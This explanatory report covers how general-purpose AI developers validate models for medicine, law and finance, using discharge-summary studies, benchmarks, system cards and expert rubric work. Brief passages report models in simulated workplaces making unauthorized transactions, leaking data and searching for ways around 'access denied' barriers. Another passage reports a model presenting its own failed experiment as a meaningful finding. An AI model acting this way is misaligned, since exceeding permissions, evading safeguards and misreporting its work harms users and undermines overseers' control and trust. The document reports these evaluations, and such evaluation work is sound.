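# How general-purpose AI developers validate their systems for medicine, law and finance

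## What does it mean to validate a general-purpose AI for professional use?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, from summarizing documents to writing code, after training on a very large body of text and other data. The companies that train these models and offer them to others are called developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers now sell their models for work that licensed professionals do under regulation, especially in medicine, law and finance. A hospital may use a model to draft letters, a law firm to search past cases, and a bank to review loan files. The organization that uses the model is called the deployer.

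Validation means gathering evidence that a particular system does a particular job safely and well enough for its intended users and setting. People often disagree about whether a medical or legal AI "works" because they have different systems, jobs or settings in mind. A high score on a medical exam is evidence about a model, but it is weaker evidence about the software a hospital buys, and weaker still about what happens on a busy ward.

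### One task, tested as model, product and deployment

Evidence can be about the model itself, the product a company builds around it, or the deployment of that product in one institution. A sector product is a version of a general-purpose model packaged for one profession, with its own tools, data connections and contract terms. The hospital discharge summary is a good running example because researchers have used it to test models, products and deployments.

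When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, an account of the stay for whoever takes over the care. Raghu Subramanian and Rosner point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that family doctors, nursing-home clinicians and, increasingly, patients rely on it. April Liang, a hospital physician quoted in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), needs 15 to 30 minutes to write each one. A model can draft the narrative from the notes in the patient's record, but it can also omit something important or hallucinate, which means confidently stating something that is false or has no source. In one case from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the software described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve as "severe", which could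 lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The ten physicians in that study reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

To test a model, researchers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare several models on the same work. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark for discharge summaries. They took the records of 30 Stanford inpatients and asked senior physicians to pick three facts about each patient that no good summary could omit, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up, for a total of 90 facts. This checklist is a simple rubric, a list of criteria for marking an open-ended answer. Fuller rubrics attach positive or negative points to each criterion.

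Marking by doctors is slow and expensive, so the team used a model grader, an AI model that marks other models' answers against a rubric. The grader was a panel of ten models that voted on whether each fact was present. To validate it, the team had seven physicians judge the same facts in 60 of the summaries and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement. On summaries from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the panel's agreement with the physicians' majority verdict was 81%, while a single physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. The grader was at least as reliable as one doctor at judging whether a listed fact appears in a text, but it could not detect the omission of a fact that nobody had listed.

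The same benchmark shows why a model's score cannot replace a test of the product. When GPT-4o received all of a patient's notes with a single instruction, its summaries contained 48% of the key facts. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers put the same model in a workflow that drafted a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, went through the remaining notes in date order, and then checked for unsupported statements. The sample was small, with 30 patients from one hospital service. The percentages are also dated, because GPT-4o is well behind the models on sale in late 2026, but the 17-point gain still came entirely from the software around the model.

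Benchmarks mostly sample ordinary cases. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail before its users do, for instance by giving it a patient record with two contradictory medication lists. Developers red-team both bare models and finished products. OpenAI (2026) reported several rounds of physician-led red-teaming for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product it launched in January 2026.

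A product test has to cover the whole configuration the hospital will buy: the model, the vendor's instructions to it, and the parts of the patient record it receives. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested such a configuration at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's electronic record software, had built GPT-4o into a drafting tool. The hospital could not change the model, and the wording of the instructions was a trade secret. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which summaries doctors had written.

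The doctor's and the software's summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but the software's were shorter and less complete. Both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's summary in routine care in 95.5% of cases, and the software's in 85.3%. This gap in trust probably matters more to a hospital than the tied scores, because points for brevity can offset a missing fact in the total. The results also slightly overstate the software's performance, because the team excluded six cases in which it failed to produce a usable summary. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a similar comparison at the University of California, San Francisco, found near-equal ratings for overall quality, but the model made 2.91 errors per summary and physicians made 1.82.

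Mehri and colleagues switched off editing to judge the raw output. In live use at Groningen, doctors must review and edit each draft, so what reaches the next clinician depends on how well a tired doctor checks fluent text. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied that step at NYU Langone Health in New York, using an Epic tool that ran on older OpenAI models. Doctors in training had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each draft, without knowing who or what had written it. They changed 31.5% of the text in the software's drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' drafts. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They judged those that began as software drafts more complete, but in 26% of comparisons they judged the version that began as a doctor's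 draft to have fewer false statements, while in 9.5% they favored the software's version on this measure. Most of those differences were slight. Light editing can mean either that a draft was good or that the editor left its errors in, so the amount of editing alone is not a reliable measure of a draft's quality.

A smaller audit, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, supports the same conclusion. One draft out of 50 described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the false details, but the least experienced one left them in.

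Deployment evidence comes from observing the product in the institution that uses it. In 2025, Stanford ran a ten-week pilot of the multi-step workflow, using a newer Google model, in a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. The physicians received drafts by email each morning, which they were free to ignore, and used the AI text for 57% of discharges. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm because it described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics without explaining that the treatment course was over and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that this draft posed no risk. The physicians' burnout scores fell, and they believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, although the time logs showed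 a saving of three minutes at most.

No bench test could have produced the findings on use, time or burnout. But the pilot had no comparison group, and most of the feedback was on drafts that doctors had already chosen to use, so the reported error rates are probably too low. Stanford University reports that the hospital turned the tool off in April 2026 to replace it with a similar one from the supplier of its records system. The pilot's results do not apply to the replacement, which has different instructions and fails in different ways. The researchers now plan a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

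### Intended use, and models that have none

All of these tests depend on knowing a product's intended use, which is the maker's own statement of what the product is for. Testers need it to work out who the users are, which errors matter and how many of them are tolerable. Omitting a normal blood result does little harm in a discharge letter but could do a great deal in a tool that recommends drug doses. Under product rules, too, the purpose the maker declares determines the risk, which in turn determines the evidence the maker must supply.

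Changing a system's declared purpose can change its legal status, even if the software stays the same. Mehri and colleagues classed GPT-4o at Groningen as documentation support with no role in diagnosis or treatment, and concluded that it was not a medical device under current European rules. That reasoning would not have held if the hospital had used the model to propose diagnoses. US device law also depends largely on intended use.

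A general-purpose model has no single purpose for its developer to declare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* help page lists, among other uses, drafting letters to insurers, summarizing patient information and reasoning through differentials (the candidate diagnoses for a set of symptoms). A clinician can move from the clerical task to the diagnostic one from one prompt to the next. Developers deal with this partly through disclaimers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of what their health products produce and exclude diagnosis and treatment from the intended use. In the November 2024 version of its Healthcare Addendum, a set of contract terms for medical customers, OpenAI ruled out uses that would make its services a medical device. It also required customers to "test the Services for accuracy" for their own use cases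 and to let only qualified staff use the output for healthcare work.

Terms like these leave validation to the deployer. This makes some sense because the hospital knows what it wants the system for and the developer often does not. But the hospital may not be able to see the instructions or choose the model, as at Groningen, and few hospitals can assemble eight clinicians to rate 292 pairs of documents whenever a vendor updates its software.

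Developers can narrow the gap by testing many uses in advance. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a physician review of 27 clinical uses of ChatGPT connected to patient records, including handoff summaries. Across 4,363 ratings, physicians judged 99.1% of responses safe. The review provides evidence about the product, which a benchmark score for the model alone does not. But the 99.1% figure combines all 27 uses, so a hospital that wants the tool for discharge summaries cannot tell how well it performs that task. Developers can also narrow the gap by restricting the product, as Epic did with a tool that drafts one section of one document. The hospital then gives up most of the model's range, but a study can test how well the tool does its one task.

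### What health privacy compliance covers

Vendors often advertise medical AI as supporting "HIPAA compliance". HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US health privacy law. Its Privacy Rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and certain health care providers, according to *Business Associates*, a guidance page from the US Department of Health and Human Services. When a hospital gives identifiable patient data to an outside company working on its behalf, that company becomes a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement.

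A business associate agreement governs how a company handles data. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* include duties to open the company's records on data use to the department and, where feasible, to return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The agreement attached to OpenAI's 2024 addendum follows this pattern, with limits on disclosure, security safeguards and a duty to report breaches. It sets no standard for the quality of answers, and in the addendum itself OpenAI disclaims responsibility for their accuracy. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) lists settings and duties for the customer, such as managing logins, encrypting devices and keeping patient data out of web searches.

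A buyer has to check privacy and accuracy separately. A signed agreement is evidence only about privacy, so a hospital could have one, follow all the privacy rules, and still send out a letter with the wrong drug dose. Without an agreement, the hospital could break the law by giving a patient's record to a model, even if the resulting summary was flawless.

### Who must show what in medicine, law and finance

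The burden of proof falls on a different party in each field. In medicine, a regulator can require a developer to obtain approval before selling a product that counts as a medical device. Legal software needs no such approval. Courts and professional bodies regulate lawyers, who are responsible for everything in their filings, however it was drafted. Financial supervisors regulate firms, and expect banks to test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, a process known as model risk management. The same developer may therefore have to give clinical evidence to a device regulator, but in law and finance only have to answer its customers' questions.

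The European Union's AI Act also applies to all three fields. The European Parliament's October 2026 briefing *AI Act* explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model is therefore not "high-risk" in itself, but a system built on it can be. The high-risk category covers uses that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and it brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A system falls into this category either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a regulated product and credit scoring as an example of a listed use.

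| Field | Main high-risk use | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | AI in regulated medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Law | AI in the administration of justice, which means tools for courts and not a law firm's own research assistant | 2 December 2027 |
| Finance | Credit scoring that can deny a person a loan | 2 December 2027 |

Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management. For now, no developer or deployer has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements in medicine,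 law or finance.

If Mehri and colleagues read device law correctly, a discharge-summary tool that only documents care would stay outside the medical device route. The amendments also help such tools, because software that only assists a user does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. But the law firm Paul, Weiss warns that an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, can also be classified as high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever purpose its maker has declared.

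## Why are general model evaluations not enough?

Before a hospital, law firm or bank can use a new model, its developer runs many tests on it. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model (Google calls its version a model card). Many of the tests measure capability. The model answers exam-style questions in science and mathematics, writes and repairs software, and works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as opening files and filling in forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well an agent operates a computer.

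Other tests check for severe risks, especially whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI tightened its security and added monitoring before releasing the model.

Developers need general evaluations to decide whether they can safely release a model to everyone. But a hospital that wants to know how often the model will make errors in discharge letters, and how serious those errors will be, gets only indirect evidence from these evaluations.

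### Professional errors in the system cards

The main result in the Astra card's health section is a score of 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5. OpenAI corrected its health scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test. Because the score is an average, readers can tell that Astra did better than Sol, but not whether Astra lost points for clumsy wording or for missing a heart attack.

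To measure factual errors in general, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and counted how often its new model, Astra, made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the older model, Sol. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were especially prone to hallucination, and it warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use. A law firm can therefore learn from this test that Astra is more reliable than Sol, but not what share of Astra's answers will be false.

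OpenAI also placed the model in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave it ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. Astra has default instructions to ask for approval before consequential actions such as purchases, but it still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%, down from 7.4% for Sol. This result is useful to a bank, but the cases were deliberately difficult, and using sales software differs from handling a bank's payments.

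Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help both researchers and attackers. These safeguards address misuse but don't prevent the model from giving a wrong answer to a doctor's honest question. Anthropic has also published some professional results. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 included scores on financial analysis, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Scores like these measure how much of the work a model gets right, but not how harmful its mistakes are.

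Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, listed results in science, mathematics, coding and running a simulated vending-machine business, but its main table had no dedicated medical, legal or financial benchmark. Google assessed severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, in a separate report.

### Professional exams as evidence

Doctors and lawyers must pass exams to get a license, so researchers gave models the same kind of questions. In medicine they mostly used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The pass mark is about 60%. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google, reported a score of 67.6%, about 17 points above the previous best. Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% within months. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical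 Challenge Problems* (2023), by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 points without being specialized for medicine.

The most famous result came from law, where OpenAI reported on releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam that US lawyers take to qualify. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, put the total score at 297 out of 400, which is a pass everywhere that uses the Uniform Bar Exam.

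Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), reproduced GPT-4's strong multiple-choice result but disputed the claim that its overall score was in the top 10%. That figure seemed to rest on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays when compared with first-time test takers. Compared with people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez also criticized the marking of the essays, which had not followed the official procedure. The top-10% figure was most misleading about the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the multiple-choice questions are.

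Within about a year, all the leading models passed, so a pass no longer distinguished between them. Small differences between top scores also meant little. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues at Google, 2024) reported a score of 91.1% on MedQA, but clinicians who rechecked the questions for the study judged 7.4% of them unfit for use because they lacked key information, had a wrong official answer or allowed more than one reading. Much of the gap to a perfect score may therefore have come from faults in the test. Newer benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models. OpenAI now considers the original HealthBench, little more than a year old, to be close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise.

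A model that passes a licensing exam may also lack practical skills that a human who passes would usually have. The exam can be short because human candidates have already had years of training and supervised practice. Someone who can answer questions about heart failure has usually also learned to read a patient's chart. GPT-4o could pass these exams comfortably, yet its discharge summaries in the Stanford benchmark left out about half of the key facts when it worked from a single instruction.

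### GDPval and the limits of one-off tasks

OpenAI tried to make evaluation more like paid work with GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues described in 2025. They took nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, in each, picked the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of computer-based work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, financial analysts and registered nurses.

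Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task had a written request, usually reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Other experts reviewed the tasks over several rounds. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A task took a human about seven hours on average.

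To score a model, OpenAI asked a professional to compare the model's work with that of another professional in the same occupation. The grader did not know which was which and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good. The main score is the share of comparisons the model won or tied. In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

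This is much better evidence than an exam score, because practitioners are judging work that a client might receive. But two experts agreed in only 71% of cases. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which the company found agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

The choice of occupations also matters. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2 beat the human baseline in every medical role in GDPval. Those roles include nurses, nurse practitioners, health service managers and administrative staff but no physicians, so the result is not evidence that the model can do a physician's job. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader objection that a sector's share of the economy is a poor guide to where the most advanced models will be useful.

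GDPval tasks are also one-off. The model gets a clear request with the relevant files attached and produces one piece of work. Nobody changes the request halfway through, and the model does not have to find out what the client really wants. OpenAI tested the effect of less clear requests by shortening them and leaving out context, and GPT-5's results got worse.

Other benchmarks include some of the disorder of real work. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase around long business projects. Its tasks draw on nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict one another. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare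 AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The same model produced acceptable work on 15.8% of those projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

These figures are not directly comparable with GDPval's, because the models and tasks differ and winning a comparison is easier than getting every detail right. But a buyer who has seen only the 83% would expect far too much of a model working alone with a large, disorderly file.

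### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In the October round, Epoch set six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the standards it uses for employees. A score of 100% meant it would be fine to hand the task over to the model.

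The leaders that month, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed.

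Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so using one model to grade another may be unreliable.

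The 17-point gap comes from a handful of tasks at one research organization, so it doesn't show that Fable is the better choice for a law firm. The order was reversed on GDPx, Kan and colleagues' benchmark of 206 specialist tasks, including legal and financial ones, where Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 16.4%. Both companies' safety filters blocked some of the tasks and lowered those scores, so this ranking also partly reflects which tasks the filters allowed. A deployer choosing between the two models will learn more from testing both on a few dozen of its own files, with its own staff marking the results, than from either ranking.

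### What general tests miss

An average score hides rare, severe errors. GDPval would count the single wrong word in the aortic valve case, "severe" for "moderate", as one lost comparison, the same as a badly formatted spreadsheet. When experts sorted GPT-5's failures on that benchmark by severity, they called about 3% catastrophic, a category for outputs such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Small tests may miss these errors entirely. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers, a test with 220 tasks has about an 80% chance of finding none. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require roughly 3,000 tasks.

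Missing context can make a good answer dangerous. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain, the answer for many adults is yes, and an examiner would accept it. But if the patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and has not mentioned it, the same answer could lead to serious bleeding. The model has to ask about other medicines or find the prescription in the record. Better models do not automatically solve this. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase, the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources.

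Local rules change which answer is correct. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task from the APEX-Agents benchmark in which a model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The files supplied with the task also include privacy laws from outside the EU. A leaked list of names and home addresses is personal data under the GDPR, and the company may have 72 hours to notify the regulator. Many US state breach laws would not cover the same list, because they apply only when a name appears with something like a social security or bank account number. A model that reasons from US law could cause a European client to miss the deadline. A benchmark can include a few tasks like this one, but it can't cover every court's filing rules or every bank's credit policy.

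Confidentiality depends on how the model does the task as well as on its answer. The folder for that GDPR task also holds files about an unrelated client. In a law firm, opening them might be a breach of duty, but a model that did so would still get full credit on a test that marks only the final memo. OpenAI's workplace tests do measure conduct. Astra leaked data at a rate of 4.5% with the default instruction to ask for approval and 4.3% without it, so the instruction made no visible difference to leaks. In a separate test with barriers such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer safeguards that customers get.

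Finally, the harm an answer causes depends on how the user acts on it. Only one of the six physicians who worked from the emergency department draft left the invented splint and dressing in. A test of the draft alone would have given the same score in all six cases.

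## Where do developers get professional expertise?

Developers get professional expertise from networks of outside advisers, professionals on their own staff, contractors supplied by data companies, and the hospitals, law firms and banks that use their products. They need this expertise to catch errors that most people without professional training would miss. For example, a doctor may notice at once that a model's answer about ibuprofen doesn't include a question about other medicines.

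### OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI has published more about its physician network than about any other experts it uses. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the network has more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, an average of about 2,700 each. The physicians judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They also point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should tell the user to see a doctor.

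Some members write answers as well as marking them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to respond better to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the network wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, comparing the new model with earlier ones.

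The network also tests products before release. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for individual health professionals, physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*.

### From a physician's comment to a test or a training signal

Suppose a physician reads the ibuprofen answer and comments that the model should have asked what else the patient takes. The comment is about one answer, but graders need a criterion they can apply to any model's answer to the same question. So the physician might write the criterion "asks whether the user takes other medicines, such as blood thinners", worth 8 points. A second criterion could subtract points for recommending ibuprofen without any warning.

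The criterion becomes part of a test item when OpenAI attaches it to a conversation. Most conversations in the original HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, were synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated them from situations that physicians had listed. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote a rubric for each one. Several physicians also validated 34 shared criteria for critical behaviors, such as sending someone with an emergency to a hospital. A model grader can then mark the responses.

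Physicians produced the conversations for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI started with 15,079 and kept 525, or about 3.5%, according to *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on the benchmark.

Developers can also use the same comment to change the model. A physician can write the answer the model should have given, and the developer can train the model to imitate it. Alternatively, in a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI says that physicians' feedback has "directly informed model training", but doesn't say how much of it went into either method. For the mental health work, the company says it wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, checked them with outside experts, and used them both to teach the model and to measure its progress.

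### Professionals on staff and partner institutions

Developers also employ professionals directly. Alan Karthikesalingam, who trained as a surgeon, helped lead the Google research behind Med-PaLM. In 2025 OpenAI hired Nate Gross, who has a medical degree and co-founded Doximity, an online network for doctors, to work on its health care strategy. People on staff can influence decisions that outside graders never see, such as whether to build a product. But they are few, and as employees they are poorly placed to judge the result independently.

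Partner institutions can show a developer how a product fits into real work. Boston Children's Hospital worked with a custom tool built on OpenAI's models before it adopted ChatGPT for Healthcare. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, studied an OpenAI-based assistant in routine care. Some banks run their own tests on financial tasks. But the developer does not automatically get the partner's data. OpenAI says it does not train models on content shared with ChatGPT for Healthcare, so the company has to learn from these hospitals mainly through their feedback and joint studies.

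### Paid lawyers and former bankers

In law and finance, much of the documented work goes through companies that recruit professionals and supply their labor to AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as the main examples and reports that some of the professionals earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

The best-known project in finance is OpenAI's Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025) describes it in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, drawing on internal documents and an anonymous source. More than 100 former investment bankers, including some from JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. These models are spreadsheets that project a company's results, for instance to estimate what its shares might be worth when it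 first sells them to the public. Business students at Harvard and MIT also took part.

A chatbot interviewed applicants for about 20 minutes, and they then took one test on financial statements and another on building a financial model. Those accepted were expected to submit one spreadsheet a week. They had to follow the industry's conventions, down to margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI confirmed only that it works with experts in many fields, whom outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay.

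Mercor is one of the largest suppliers of professional expertise. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, and that its website gave an average rate of $86 an hour. The contractors use detailed rubrics to grade how well a model does small tasks such as drafting a legal brief or a financial memo. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates in *Mercor* that the company's gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, about four times the rate at the end of 2025.

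Mercor advertises pay of $55 to more than $150 an hour for lawyers in *Explore open AI roles for lawyers*. Its *Lawyers (T14)* posting, aimed at graduates of leading US law schools, offered $100 to $150 for checking AI-written legal documents and for writing and scoring test questions. *Explore AI training roles for business professionals* lists pay of $50 to more than $100 an hour, or up to $1,000 for a finished piece of work. Mercor tells applicants on the same page that graders "decide what the models learn to treat as correct".

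Mercor promises in another posting that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer or client, so these contractors cannot hand over their old files. A lawyer can draw on years of merger work when writing a task, but has to invent or rebuild the documents. This protects clients, but the resulting documents may have fewer of the contradictions and missing pages that make real files difficult.

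*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, is the best published account of how lawyers and finance experts write rubrics. The researchers recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks based on questions that they or their clients had faced. Each task came with 10 to 30 criteria, worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. One criterion deducted points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it was irrelevant to the question.

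Every criterion had to cover a single point and include all the information needed to mark it. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert then read the rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

OpenAI's recruitment for GDPval was at least as demanding. Candidates needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and the law firms Kirkland & Ellis and White & Case. At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five.

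### The OpenAI and Harvey case-law model

OpenAI and Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, once tried to add legal expertise to a model by training it on case law. Harvey had found that neither a search tool nor ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) was good enough for research into past cases. The two companies announced the custom model in April 2024. They had started with Delaware cases and then added the rest of US case law, about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total.

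Harvey showed lawyers at ten large firms side-by-side answers from the custom model and GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the lawyers preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time, but the comparison did not measure how often the preferred answers were legally correct.

Harvey did not keep this approach as its main strategy. In May 2025 the company announced that it would also offer models from Anthropic and Google, and reported that several newer general-purpose models were outperforming its own earlier system on its benchmark of legal tasks. The next month it agreed to add case law from the legal publisher LexisNexis to its product. Looking up cases when a lawyer asks a question has a practical advantage over training a model on them, because the model would have to be retrained to reflect that a court had overruled a decision. Lawyers still contribute expertise when cases are looked up,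 but mostly through tasks, rubrics and instructions.

### How often experts disagree

A rubric score depends on a professional's judgment, and another professional might have judged differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician judgments that OpenAI had released with HealthBench. Each judgment was about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

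Disagreement at that level is more serious than it may look, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would still agree in about 65% of cases. But doctors also disagree in ordinary practice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis only about 75% of the time.

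Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, which was almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about whether the model should seek more context, such as the one in the ibuprofen example. Developers could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller test cases, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

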